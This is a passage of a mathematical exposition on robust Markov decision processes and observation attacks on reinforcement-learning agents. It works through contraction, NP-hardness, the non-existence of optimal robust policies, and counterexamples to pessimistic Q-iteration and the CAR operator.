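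Without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be NP-hard. One proof uses the problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point exactly once. The agent has no choices and earns 1 whenever it is at its starting point. The adversary moves it along the network's links, but the probabilities of entering each point must add up to 1, as the probabilities of leaving it do. This restriction links the adversary's choices across states and keeps the average time between visits to the starting point to at most $n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of points. The adversary can reduce the agent's return to $1/(1-\gamma^n)$ exactly when such a round trip exists, so computing the worst-case return would solve the round-trip problem. The state-by-state evaluation operator is still a contraction here, but its fixed point solves an easier problem, in which the adversary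 chooses each state's transitions separately.

### Robust policy iteration

Robust policy iteration also works for rectangular sets. It first computes the exact worst-case value of the current policy by solving the adversary's MDP. In each state, it then picks the actions that the max-min operator selects for those values, and repeats both steps. The error shrinks by at least the factor $\gamma$ per round, as in value iteration, but each round takes much more computation.

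Policy iteration often needs far fewer rounds than this bound suggests. In the example with failing switches, suppose the initial policy always stays, which is worth 0. The first improvement changes the policy to switch in both states, which is worth 9, and the next round changes nothing. Value iteration starting from all zeros takes 43 sweeps to come within 0.1 of that value.

The scheme resembles an algorithm that Hoffman and Karp published in 1966 for stochastic games, in which two players jointly control the transitions. For games in which the players take turns and have finitely many actions, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that the number of rounds the algorithm needs is polynomial in the number of states and actions if the discount factor is fixed. This bound does not depend on the size or precision of the rewards and probabilities. An sa-rectangular robust MDP with finitely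 many choices for the adversary is such a game because the agent picks an action and the adversary then picks a transition.

Policy iteration makes progress because when the agent changes its action in one state to improve the worst case there, no other state's worst-case value falls.

### Without discounting

At $\gamma=1$ the total reward usually grows without limit, so the natural goal is the average reward per step, which is 0.9 in the example with failing switches. For a fixed policy $\pi$ and a candidate average $g$, the robust update becomes

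$$(T_gV)(s)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\Big[r(s,a)-g+\min_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{sa}}\sum_{s'}p(s')V(s')\Big].$$

Adding a constant to every entry of $V$ adds the same constant to every entry of $T_gV$. Two tables that differ by a constant therefore stay the same distance apart when $T_g$ is applied, so $T_g$ is not a contraction in any norm. But only differences between states matter here, so we can measure distance with a semi-norm that assigns distance 0 to tables that differ by a constant.

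Xu, Mondal and Aggarwal (2025), in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a semi-norm in which the robust operator does contract. They start with a single transition matrix $P$ for the policy. The chain must be irreducible (every state can reach every other) and aperiodic (visits do not follow a fixed cycle). Let $E$ be the matrix whose rows all equal the long-run distribution over states, and let $Q=P-E$. All eigenvalues of $Q$ have absolute value below 1, so some norm $\|\cdot\|_Q$ satisfies $\|Qx\|_Q\le\alpha\|x\|_Q$ with $\alpha<1$. The semi-norm is

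$$\|x\|_P=\|Qx\|_Q+\epsilon\,\inf_c\|x-c\mathbf{1}\|_Q,\qquad 0<\epsilon<1-\alpha,$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is the table of ones. Since $QP=Q^2$, applying $P$ to $x$ shrinks the first term by at least $\alpha$. The second term becomes at most $\epsilon\|Qx\|_Q$, because $Px$ differs from the constant table $Ex$ by exactly $Qx$. The total is at most $(\alpha+\epsilon)\|x\|_P$, and $\alpha+\epsilon<1$.

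The robust version needs a single semi-norm that works for all the adversary's choices. Xu and colleagues build it from the most that any sequence of these choices can stretch a value table. They assume a compact, sa-rectangular uncertainty set whose nominal chain, the one at its centre, is irreducible and aperiodic. If the set is small enough, the other chains are also irreducible and aperiodic.

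A policy that always tries to switch states shows why aperiodicity matters. If no switch ever fails, the agent alternates between the two states, and each sweep reverses the sign of $V(s_1)-V(s_2)$ without shrinking it. If switches fail with probability 0.1 in both states, each sweep multiplies this difference by $-0.8$. The general argument doesn't cover the case where the adversary can choose any failure probability from 0 to 0.1, because that range includes the alternating chain. The update still contracts by a factor of 0.9 in this case, because the adversary has no incentive to set the failure probability to 0 in both states at once.

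Xu and colleagues use this contraction to show that estimating a policy's worst-case average reward to accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ samples from a simulator of the nominal chain, up to logarithmic factors. Their theorem covers only policy evaluation. In *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Roch, Atia and colleagues (2025) find a near-optimal policy without relying on contraction. They adapt Halpern iteration, which mixes each new table with the starting table, whose weight shrinks at each step. For $S$ states and $A$ actions, their method needs about $SA\mathcal{H}^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, where $\mathcal{H}$ measures how much the starting state can matter under the optimal policy.

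Roch and colleagues assume that under every deterministic policy and every choice by the adversary, the agent ends up in the same group of states wherever it starts. The switching example violates this, since an agent that always stays never leaves its initial state. Observation attacks can cause the same problem even for a good policy, because swapping the labels turns an agent that always switches into one that always stays.

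### One rule for several true states

For a fixed policy, an observation attack is a special case of a robust MDP. Each display the attacker may show in a true state determines an expected reward and a distribution over next states, and the attacker's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. The attack is therefore an s-rectangular choice of rewards and transitions jointly, and the contraction that Zhang and colleagues proved for evaluation follows from robust MDP theory. Grand-Clément shows that joint uncertainty about rewards and transitions can make even the minimization in a single state NP-hard when rewards depend on the next state. Observation attacks avoid this because the attacker only has to compare the displays in $B(s)$.

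The correspondence no longer holds when the agent chooses its policy. In a robust MDP, the agent chooses action probabilities separately for each true state. Under an observation attack, it chooses them for each observation, so if the attacker can produce the same observation in two true states, the agent must use the same action probabilities in both whenever it sees that observation. The agent can maximize separately in each state only if no two true states share a possible observation, in which case the observation reveals the true state.

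One could ignore this and maximize separately in each true state, using the evaluation operator $L_\pi$ for a fixed policy:

$$(MV)(s)=\max_\pi\,(L_\pi V)(s).$$

This operator contracts by $\gamma$, for the same reason as the max-min operator. In the switching example, however, it converges to 10, as if there were no attack. It selects the policy "always $a_2$" for $s_1$ and "always $a_1$" for $s_2$, and each guarantees a switch from its state whatever the attacker shows. No agent can follow both policies. If an agent picks $a_2$ with probability $q_1$ on seeing $s_1$ and $q_2$ on seeing $s_2$, the attacker can limit the probability of a switch to $\min(q_1,q_2)$ in $s_1$ and $1-\max(q_1,q_2)$ in $s_2$. These sum to at most 1, but a value of 10 requires both to be 1. An agent that picks actions at random gets 5.

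Non-rectangular uncertainty sets make robust value iteration underestimate the return. With a shared failure budget, the update gives the adversary too much freedom and computes 9 instead of the true 9.45. This error is at least safe, whereas under observation attacks, maximizing state by state gives the agent too much freedom and yields a value higher than any memoryless policy can achieve.

Local improvement also fails. The policy "always $a_1$" has a worst-case value of 0 at $s_1$ and 1 at $s_2$. Changing the action for either display alone lowers the value at $s_2$ to 0 without raising the value at $s_1$, and changing both swaps the two values.

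Like an agent whose observations are attacked, an adversary in a robust MDP can have to act without knowing the current state. Grand-Clément considers an adversary that must choose transitions for all states at each step before it sees the current one. In an example with two states and a single action, the agent earns 1 whenever it stays in the same state, and the adversary can send it from either state to either state. This is the switching example with the roles reversed, since now the adversary wants to switch but has to make one choice for both states. Suppose the adversary knows the starting state and $\gamma=0.9$. If it chooses between the two states with the same probabilities at every step, the agent earns at least 4.99. If it keeps track of where it last sent the agent, it can alternate between the states, and the agent earns 0. In general, such an adversary has to reason about probability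 distributions over states, and the evaluation operator on functions of these distributions again contracts by $\gamma$.

An agent that stores only one value per true state could instead use a single rule for each observation during every sweep. The values then describe a policy the agent can follow, but the contraction proof no longer applies. The proof requires the action in $s$ to be the best one for $s$, whereas a shared rule may suit another state that could produce the same observation. The sweeps may therefore never converge.

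## Is there always a best policy under observation attacks?

There isn't always a best policy under observation attacks. An ordinary MDP has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, but Zhang and colleagues prove that an SA-MDP may not. By their Theorem 3, a randomized policy can have a worst-case value that no deterministic policy matches from every state. By their Theorem 4, there may be no optimal robust policy, meaning no memoryless policy whose worst-case value is the highest from every state. An algorithm may therefore have no such policy to find, whatever update it uses.

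### The three-state example

A single example proves both theorems. It has three states and two actions, "stay" and "move". Moving leads from $S_1$ to $S_2$, from $S_2$ to $S_3$, and from $S_3$ back to $S_1$. The agent earns 1 for moving out of $S_1$ and for staying in $S_2$ or $S_3$, and nothing otherwise. The attacker may show any state as any other, and $\gamma=0.99$. (The list of transitions in the paper's appendix contradicts the values given there; the version described here reproduces those values.)

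Without an attack, the best policy leaves $S_1$ and then stays put, which earns 1 at every step and 100 in total. The attacker can reduce the total to 0 by showing $S_2$ when the true state is $S_1$, and $S_1$ otherwise. The same approach works against the six of the eight deterministic policies that stay when shown some states and move when shown others, while the remaining two always take the same action.

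| Policy | From $S_1$ | From $S_2$ | From $S_3$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| Stay with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Stay with probability 0.9 | 60.7 | 65.9 | 63.4 |

Tossing a coin beats "always move" from every state and beats "always stay" from $S_1$, so no deterministic policy matches it from every state. This proves Theorem 3. Zhang and colleagues use an even coin toss in their proofs, but the last row of the table shows that a biased coin is better from all three states.

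In the example for Theorem 4, no policy is best from both $S_1$ and $S_2$. A value of 100 from $S_2$ requires a reward at every step, so the agent must always stay there. Because the attacker can show it anything, the agent must choose to stay whatever it is shown. That policy has a value of 0 from $S_1$, where choosing actions by coin toss has a value of 50.

### Both facts in the switching example

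The switching example shows the same two failures at every discount factor, and it is small enough to work out the best policy for each starting state.

In this example, the agent loses nothing by ignoring the display. Suppose an arbitrary policy plays $a_1$ with probability $p$ on seeing $s_1$. An attacker who always shows $s_1$ makes the agent play $a_1$ with probability $p$ at every step. The policy's worst-case value therefore cannot exceed the value of the simpler rule "play $a_1$ with probability $p$, whatever the display". No attack can affect this rule, so its worst-case value is at least as high as the policy's from both states. The argument works whenever the attacker can show the same display in every state, as in the three-state example.

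It remains to choose $p$. The agent switches with probability $1-p$ from $s_1$ and with probability $p$ from $s_2$. Wherever it is now, it will next be in $s_1$ with probability $p$ and in $s_2$ with probability $1-p$. From the second step onwards, its expected reward is therefore $p(1-p)+(1-p)p=2p(1-p)$ per step, and

$$V(s_1)=(1-p)+\frac{2\gamma p(1-p)}{1-\gamma},\qquad V(s_2)=p+\frac{2\gamma p(1-p)}{1-\gamma}.$$

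| $p$ | $V(s_1)$ at $\gamma=0.5$ | $V(s_2)$ at $\gamma=0.5$ | $V(s_1)$ at $\gamma=0.9$ | $V(s_2)$ at $\gamma=0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1.125 | 0.625 | 4.125 | 3.625 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 1.125 | 3.625 | 4.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The deterministic policies are $p=0$ and $p=1$, and each has value 0 from one of the states. A coin toss has value $1/(2(1-\gamma))$ from both, so no deterministic policy matches it in both states.

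There is no best policy either. $V(s_1)$ is highest at

$$p=\frac12-\frac{1-\gamma}{4\gamma},$$

or at $p=0$ if $\gamma$ is below 1/3. By symmetry, $V(s_2)$ is highest equally far above 1/2. At $\gamma=0.5$ the two peaks are at 1/4 and 3/4. They move closer together as $\gamma$ grows but never meet while $\gamma<1$.

Randomizing helps because one number $p$ controls the agent's behaviour in both states. The term $p(1-p)$ is largest at $p = 1/2$, where the agent switches reasonably often from either state. In an ordinary MDP, the agent sets its probabilities separately for each state, so it can always take the best action in each.

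The conflict between starting states can be mild or severe. For $\gamma\ge1/3$, using the best $p$ for $s_1$ instead of $p=1/2$ gains $(1-\gamma)/(8\gamma)$ from that state, which is 0.125 at $\gamma=0.5$ and 0.014 at $\gamma=0.9$. The gain is small because the starting state affects only the first reward. In the three-state example, an agent that always stays never leaves its starting state, so the choice of policy can make a difference of 100 even at $\gamma=0.99$.

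Both failures were already known from problems without an attacker. Satinder Singh, Tommi Jaakkola and Michael Jordan showed in 1994 that under partial observation a randomized memoryless policy can beat every deterministic one, and that there may be no memoryless policy that is best from every state. An attacker who always shows the same display turns the switching example into a partially observed problem with a single, uninformative observation.

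### Fixing the starting distribution

If the probability of each starting state is known, the values from different states can be averaged into a single score. Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, study teams of agents that share a reward, with a separate attacker for each agent. A single agent is a special case. Their Theorem 4.11 guarantees that, with finitely many states and actions, some policy maximizes

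$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,\min_\nu V^{\pi,\nu}(s),$$

where $\mu(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $V^{\pi,\nu}$ is the value of policy $\pi$ under attack $\nu$.

The proof relies on continuity. Rewards far in the future contribute almost nothing, so a slight change in the policy's probabilities changes its value only slightly under any attack. The worst-case value is therefore continuous in these probabilities. Since the set of policies is closed and bounded, it reaches its maximum at some policy. This proves that a best policy exists but gives no method for finding it.

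In the switching example, let $w$ be the probability of starting in $s_1$. The best choice is

$$p=\frac12-\frac{(2w-1)(1-\gamma)}{4\gamma},$$

or the nearest of 0 and 1 if this falls outside that range. At $\gamma=0.5$, $p$ is 1/4 for a certain start in $s_1$, 1/2 for an even chance, and 3/4 for a certain start in $s_2$.

This solution conflicts with value iteration, which relies on the best plan now still being best after one step. At $\gamma=0.5$, an agent that starts in $s_1$ should use $p=1/4$. After one step it is in $s_2$ with probability 3/4, and the best choice when planning afresh from there is $p=0.625$. The best memoryless policy for the whole problem is therefore not the best one for the steps that remain, so an update can't build it by choosing the best continuation at each step.

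Han and colleagues give an example with two agents. The agents earn 1 in $s_1$ if they choose the same action and 1 in $s_2$ if they choose different actions. The state changes only when they choose the same action. At $\gamma=0.99$, always choosing different actions is worth 0 from $s_1$ and 100 from $s_2$, while always choosing the same action is worth 50.25 from $s_1$ and 49.75 from $s_2$. If one agent chooses its action by tossing a coin at each step, the team gets 50 from either state. None of these policies is best from both states, but if the game always starts in $s_2$, the team should always choose different actions.

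Han and colleagues pursue this objective in larger problems by training agents and attackers against each other with gradient steps. In a simulated task where three agents had to cover three landmarks, their agents scored an average of −401 per episode under trained attackers, while the best of three other methods averaged −516. The attackers had trained against Han and colleagues' agents, so attackers trained against the other methods might have lowered those methods' scores further.

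### Equilibria

Another approach is to look for an equilibrium, a policy and an attack such that neither side can gain from any state by changing only its own behaviour. For a single agent, the policy in any equilibrium is an optimal robust policy, so where no optimal robust policy exists, there is no equilibrium. Suppose $\pi^*$ and $\nu^*$ form an equilibrium. Since $\nu^*$ is the worst attack on $\pi^*$, the worst-case value of $\pi^*$ is its value under $\nu^*$. Any other policy earns no more than this under $\nu^*$, so its worst-case value is no higher.

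Han and colleagues prove that an equilibrium may not exist in their games either. Each state has its own equilibrium, but the equilibria of two states can require different actions for the same observation.

He, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty*, arrive at a positive result. In their model the attacker takes an action $b$ in the true state $s$, and the agent sees $f(s,b)$. They make five assumptions:

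- Rewards are bounded.
- There are finitely many states and actions.
- Transition probabilities and rewards do not change over time.
- For each fixed $s$, the function $f(s,\cdot)$ is a bijection, so each permitted display corresponds to exactly one action of the attacker.
- All agents share the same reward function.

They derive from these assumptions that a max-min update is a $\gamma$-contraction, that its fixed point is the best worst-case value, and that an equilibrium exists.

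The contraction holds, but the switching example contradicts the other two conclusions. The example satisfies all five assumptions if the attacker's actions are the displays themselves, so that $f(s,b)=b$. He et al. take the bijection assumption to mean that every deterministic attack permutes the states, but it only concerns the attacker's options within one true state. It rules out very little, since the attacker can still show $s_1$ in both states.

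The proof solves a separate game for each true state and then treats the agent's solutions as a single policy. This step is wrong because the solutions can conflict, as they do in the switching example.

For a single agent, this max-min update is the operator $M$, which maximizes separately in each true state and ignores the attack in the switching example. It does so in every SA-MDP. For a given true state $s$, the best rule is to play the best action for $s$ on every display, and no attack can interfere with that. Hence

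$$\max_\pi\min_{z\in B(s)}\sum_a\pi(a\mid z)\,Q(s,a)=\max_a Q(s,a).$$

The perturbation sets no longer appear, so the fixed point is always the value without an attack. The learning algorithm that He and colleagues propose estimates the same fixed point from experience. Han and colleagues prove the same contraction property but use the fixed point only to define equilibria for one state at a time.

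### Attacks that can be decoded

Strengthening the bijection assumption so that every attack must permute the states would still not guarantee a best policy. In the switching example, the attacker could then only keep the labels or swap them. Suppose the agent plays $a_1$ with probability $p_1$ on seeing $s_1$ and $p_2$ on seeing $s_2$. With correct labels, it switches from $s_1$ with probability $1-p_1$ and from $s_2$ with probability $p_2$. With swapped labels, these probabilities become $1-p_2$ and $p_1$.

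These four numbers add up to 2, so under at least one of the attacks the two switching probabilities add up to at most 1. The agent then does no better than some policy that ignores the display. At $\gamma=0.5$, any policy that ignores the display has a value of at most 1 from at least one state. An optimal robust policy would have to guarantee 1.125 from both states, because $p=1/4$ guarantees that value from $s_1$ and $p=3/4$ guarantees it from $s_2$.

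An attack that always applies the same permutation to the states is harmless if the agent knows the permutation in advance. Han and colleagues prove that the problem then reduces to an attack-free one with the states renamed. If the labels are always swapped in the switching example, the agent should play $a_1$ on seeing $s_1$ and $a_2$ on seeing $s_2$, which earns the full 10 at $\gamma=0.9$.

More generally, an attack does no harm if no two states can produce the same display, since the agent can then infer the true state from the display. This condition is very restrictive in an SA-MDP because the displays are themselves states. With $n$ states, there are $n$ perturbation sets that cannot overlap and only $n$ displays, so each set contains exactly one display and the attacker can only apply a fixed permutation.

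Attacks may do less damage when observations are richer than states. For example, an attacker might be able to alter an image of an obstacle in thousands of ways without making it look like any image of a clear road. Confusing two states also does less damage when they share a best action.

### How hard is it to compute a good defence?

Even when a best policy exists for a given start, finding it can be intractable. McMahan and colleagues prove that under observation attacks it is NP-hard to find a defence within any fixed error $\varepsilon$ of the best one, even if both sides use memoryless policies. A fixed attack is enough for their proof, because the agent then faces a partially observable MDP, for which approximate planning was already known to be NP-hard.

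The source of the difficulty can be seen in a small example built from a logical formula, whose clauses each contain three different variables, such as "$x$ or not $y$ or $z$". Each episode starts at a random clause and goes through its variables one at a time. The agent sees only the variable's name and answers "true" or "false". If the answer satisfies the clause, the agent receives a reward and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode moves to the next variable, and the available reward grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ to offset discounting. If no answer satisfies the clause, the agent receives nothing.

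A deterministic memoryless agent always gives the same answer for the same variable. So its policy is an assignment of truth values, and the policy's value is the fraction of clauses that the assignment satisfies. A randomized policy cannot achieve a higher value than the best assignment. A policy with value 1 exists exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula, and deciding whether such an assignment exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT.

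Even finding a memoryless policy within 0.1 of the best is NP-hard at any fixed positive discount factor. This follows from Johan Håstad's 2001 proof that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than slightly over 7/8 of the clauses. Each state in this construction has only one possible display, so the attacker makes no choices, and the difficulty comes entirely from having to use one rule for many hidden situations.

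The defender's problem is much easier without observation attacks. If the attacker can change the true state, the agent's action or the reward, but the agent always sees the true state before it acts, then the two sides take turns with full information. For an attacker who only wants to minimize the agent's reward, McMahan and colleagues prove that the defender can compute an optimal memoryless defence by planning in polynomial time, provided that rewards take finitely many values or the attacker cannot change them.

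For problems with a fixed number of steps, their method also handles attackers with other goals. It works backwards from the last step. For each state and action, it computes the attacker's best reply, then picks the action that leaves the agent best off after that reply. The agent has no reason to randomize, because the attacker sees the chosen action before replying. An observation attacker has to choose what to show the agent before the agent draws its action, so randomizing can help against it.

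Observation attacks can also be easy to defend against if the agent can avoid the places where they happen. McMahan and colleagues tested a 10-by-10 grid with lava cells, where the attacker could act only in two corner regions. The best policy without an attack had a value of 3, but attacks on observations reduced it to −100 and attacks on actions to −160. A policy that took a different route, between the two regions, still had a value of 3 under any permitted attack.

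The hardness result limits what robust value iteration can achieve. At a fixed discount factor, an update that contracts by $\gamma$ needs only about $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ sweeps to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. If each sweep also took polynomial time and the result always gave a near-optimal memoryless policy, the algorithm would solve an NP-hard problem in polynomial time. Unless P = NP, no such update exists for observation attacks in general, so the max-min update, which contracts and has polynomial-time sweeps, must give the wrong answer on some problems.

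The limit does not apply to the worst-case evaluation of a fixed policy, because that involves no choice of policy. It also doesn't rule out fast and accurate methods for problems with special structure, and it leaves open how an update fails. An update that takes little compute and chooses its policy again at every sweep might converge to a poor policy or never converge.

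## What happens when the policy is chosen again at every sweep?

If an algorithm chooses its policy again at every sweep, its table may never converge, and even if it does, the resulting policy may be worthless under attack. Two published updates produce these two outcomes on the switching example. Both store a table $Q(s,a)$ for true states and require known transitions, rewards and perturbation sets.

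### Pessimistic Q-iteration and the CAR operator

Sun and Zheng call their update pessimistic Q-iteration. It starts from a table of zeros and repeats three steps.

1. For every display $z$, choose the action with the best worst case over the true states that $z$ could hide:
$$\pi_n(z)=\arg\max_a\,\min_{s\in B^{-1}(z)}Q_n(s,a).$$
2. For every true state $s$, find the display that leads the agent to the worst action for $s$:
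$$\nu_n(s)=\arg\min_{z\in B(s)}Q_n(s,\pi_n(z)).$$
3. Update every entry as if this policy and this attack applied from the next state on:
$$Q_{n+1}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,Q_n\big(s',\pi_n(\nu_n(s'))\big).$$

Earlier defences chose actions from true states during training and from falsified ones afterwards. The rule in the first step was meant to fix this mismatch, so Pessimistic Q-iteration chooses actions from observed states throughout. It considers only deterministic policies, so it can never return a policy that chooses actions at random.

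Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, proposed the consistent adversarial robust (CAR) operator:

$$(T_{\text{car}}Q)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\min_{z\in B(s')}Q\big(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q(z,a')\big).$$

The last two steps are the same as in pessimistic Q-iteration, but in the first step the agent takes the action that looks best for the displayed state, as if the display were true. When the obstacle detector, which can miss obstacles, reads "clear", an agent following the CAR rule drives on. A pessimistic agent compares the worst outcomes of driving and braking, and brakes if a crash is bad enough.

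The minimum and the maximum in the CAR operator refer to different states. The agent maximizes over the entries for $z$, while the attacker minimizes over the entries for $s'$. This makes the update a bilevel problem rather than an ordinary minimax problem, as Li and colleagues point out. (A later version of the work, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error*, misprints the definition in its main text with $s'$ in both places, which would remove the attack. Its appendix has the correct formula.)

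### Why neither update contracts

In ordinary value iteration, two nearby tables can disagree about the best action in a state only if both actions are almost equally good there. Under an observation attack, the agent can be almost indifferent between two actions whose values in the true state are far apart. The CAR agent compares the actions' values in the displayed state, while the pessimistic agent compares their worst-case values, which may come from different true states. In both updates, a tiny change in the table can change the chosen action, and the update then uses that action's value in a state where the two actions' values differ greatly.

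The switching example shows this for pessimistic Q-iteration. After one sweep, every table has the form

$$Q(s,a_1)=r(s,a_1)+x,\qquad Q(s,a_2)=r(s,a_2)+y,$$

where $x$ is the discounted value of arriving in $s_1$ and $y$ that of arriving in $s_2$. Each action earns nothing in one of the two states, so the worst case is $x$ for $a_1$ and $y$ for $a_2$. Either display could hide either state, so the agent plays the same action on both. It plays $a_1$ if $x>y$ and $a_2$ if $y>x$. One sweep then changes the pair as follows:

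$$(x,y)\to\begin{cases}(\gamma x,\ \gamma(1+x)) & \text{if the agent plays } a_1,\\ (\gamma(1+y),\ \gamma y) & \text{if the agent plays } a_2.\end{cases}$$

The tables $(x,y)=(\delta,0)$ and $(x,y)=(0,\delta)$ are $\delta$ apart. One sweep turns them into $(\gamma\delta,\gamma(1+\delta))$ and $(\gamma(1+\delta),\gamma\delta)$, which are $\gamma$ apart. At $\gamma=0.5$ and $\delta=0.001$, the sweep multiplies the distance by 500. Contraction therefore fails at every positive discount factor, whereas Sun and Zheng's counterexample needs $\gamma$ above 10/11.

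For the CAR operator, Li and colleagues prove the same failure in Theorem 29. The states are the points between −1 and 1, there are two actions, and the attacker can shift the displayed point by up to $\epsilon$. The proof compares two tables that differ by at most $\delta$:

| True state $s$ | $Q_1(s,a_1)$ | $Q_1(s,a_2)$ | $Q_2(s,a_1)$ | $Q_2(s,a_2)$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0 | $2n$ | $n$ | $2n$ | $n$ |
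| from $\epsilon/8$ to $3\epsilon/8$ | $2\delta$ | $\delta$ | $\delta$ | $2\delta$ |
| above $\epsilon/2$ | $n$ | $2n$ | $n$ | $2n$ |

Straight lines join the values in between. In the middle region, all values are close to zero, and the better action differs between the two tables.

Suppose that every action leads to the state $-3\epsilon/4$. From there the attacker can show points in the middle region but none beyond it. Under $Q_1$, the agent plays $a_1$ at every point the attacker can show, which is worth $2n$ in the true state. Under $Q_2$, the attacker shows a point in the middle region, and the agent plays $a_2$, which is worth $n$. One update therefore turns two tables that are $\delta$ apart into tables that are $\gamma n$ apart, and $n$ can be arbitrarily large.

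The published proof fails because it puts the next state at $-\epsilon/2$. From that state the attacker can also show points near $\epsilon/2$, where $Q_1$ favours $a_2$ as well, so both tables give $n$ and the gap disappears. Moving the state to $-3\epsilon/4$ repairs the proof. If bounded rewards rule out large $n$, shrinking $\delta$ with $n$ fixed still makes the expansion factor $\gamma n/\delta$ arbitrarily large.

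### A cycle at every positive discount factor

An update that isn't a contraction may still converge. Sun and Zheng say only that the iterates of pessimistic Q-iteration "may not converge in general", and relate this to the fact that an SA-MDP may have no optimal robust policy. Direct calculation shows that the iterates don't converge in the switching example. In the table below, they start from zeros at $\gamma=0.5$, with ties resolved in favour of $a_1$.

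| Sweep | $(s_1,a_1)$ | $(s_2,a_1)$ | $(s_1,a_2)$ | $(s_2,a_2)$ | Action chosen next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $a_1$ (tie) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | $a_1$ (tie) |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $a_2$ |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.25 | $a_1$ |
| 4 | 0.375 | 1.375 | 1.875 | 0.875 | $a_2$ |
| limit of odd sweeps | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | $a_1$ |
| limit of even sweeps | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 1 | $a_2$ |

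If the agent always plays $a_1$, it earns 1 when it starts in $s_2$ and nothing when it starts in $s_1$. Arriving in $s_2$ therefore looks better, so the next sweep chooses $a_2$, which leads there. Once the agent always plays $a_2$, arriving in $s_1$ looks better, and the following sweep chooses $a_1$ again.

The same thing happens at every $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1. Let $m$ be the larger of $x$ and $y$. After a sweep the larger number is $\gamma(1+m)$, the smaller is $\gamma m$, and the larger one now belongs to the other action. The agent therefore changes its action at every sweep, while $m$ approaches $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. In the limit, $(x,y)$ alternates between

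$$\Big(\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad\Big(\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma},\ \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The two tables are exactly $\gamma$ apart. No starting table avoids the cycle if ties go to the same action on both displays. If ties went to different actions, the iteration from zeros would stop at the reward table, but any difference between $x$ and $y$ would restart the cycle.

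Changing the metric doesn't make the sweep a contraction, although it did help for average rewards in robust MDPs. A contraction in any metric would bring the two tables of the cycle closer together, but a sweep only swaps them, so the distance between them stays the same.

The usual stopping rule also fails because of the cycle, since the change per sweep never stays below any threshold smaller than $\gamma$. Stopping after a fixed number of sweeps gives a misleading answer. At $\gamma=0.9$, the policy selected in one of the two tables is "always $a_1$", with values of 9 in $s_1$ and 10 in $s_2$, but its true worst-case values are 0 and 1.

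These inflated values are those of a different agent, one that alternates between $a_1$ and $a_2$ according to the time step. A memoryless policy cannot choose its actions this way. The alternating agent switches states at every step, except perhaps the first, even when its observations are attacked. *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (2020) uses the term "delusional bias" for a similar error in learning with approximate values, where estimates rely on sequences of actions that no single available greedy policy can carry out.

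### Convergence to a poor policy

On the same example, the CAR operator converges after one sweep. Starting from zeros, that sweep gives the reward table, with 1 for switching and 0 for staying. The greedy policy for this table is optimal without an attack but earns nothing when the attacker swaps the labels. The second sweep therefore adds nothing to the rewards, and the table stays the same.

The update converges to the same limit from every other starting table. While $x$ and $y$ differ by less than 1, each sweep multiplies both by $\gamma$. If they differ by more than 1, a single sweep reduces the difference to $\gamma$. The operator is still not a contraction here, because one sweep takes the pairs $(1.01,0)$ and $(0.99,0)$ from 0.02 apart to $2.01\gamma$ apart.

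The CAR operator therefore ends with the same policy as ordinary value iteration and adds no protection. That policy's worst-case value is 0 from both states, while random play guarantees $1/(2(1-\gamma))$.

At a fixed point of either update, the table correctly evaluates the policy $\pi$ that it selects. The value $V(s)=\min_{z\in B(s)}Q(s,\pi(z))$ satisfies the evaluation equation $V=L_\pi V$, whose only solution is the worst-case value of $\pi$. A user could therefore see from the CAR table that its policy is worth nothing under attack. However, the equation doesn't compare that policy with any other.

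Li and colleagues state two conditions under which the CAR operator has the right fixed point. By the first half of their Theorem 6, if an optimal robust policy exists, its worst-case Q-function is a fixed point. The switching example has no such policy, so it doesn't contradict this, but a small variant does. Suppose that both actions lead to $s_2$ from either state, and that the attacker can again show either state as the other. The rewards are:

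| | $a_1$ | $a_2$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $s_1$ | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| $s_2$ | 1 | 0 |

At $\gamma=0.9$, "always $a_1$" is an optimal robust policy, worth 9.1 from $s_1$ and 10 from $s_2$. It gives up 0.1 of reward in $s_1$ to be safe in $s_2$. Its Q-function is the reward table plus 9. The CAR agent plays $a_2$ when it sees $s_1$, because $a_2$ is slightly better there. In $s_2$ the attacker always shows $s_1$, so the agent plays $a_2$ and earns nothing. One sweep from the reward table plus 9 gives the reward table plus 8.1, and further sweeps converge to the reward table alone. The resulting policy has a worst-case value of 0.1 from $s_1$ and 0 from $s_2$.

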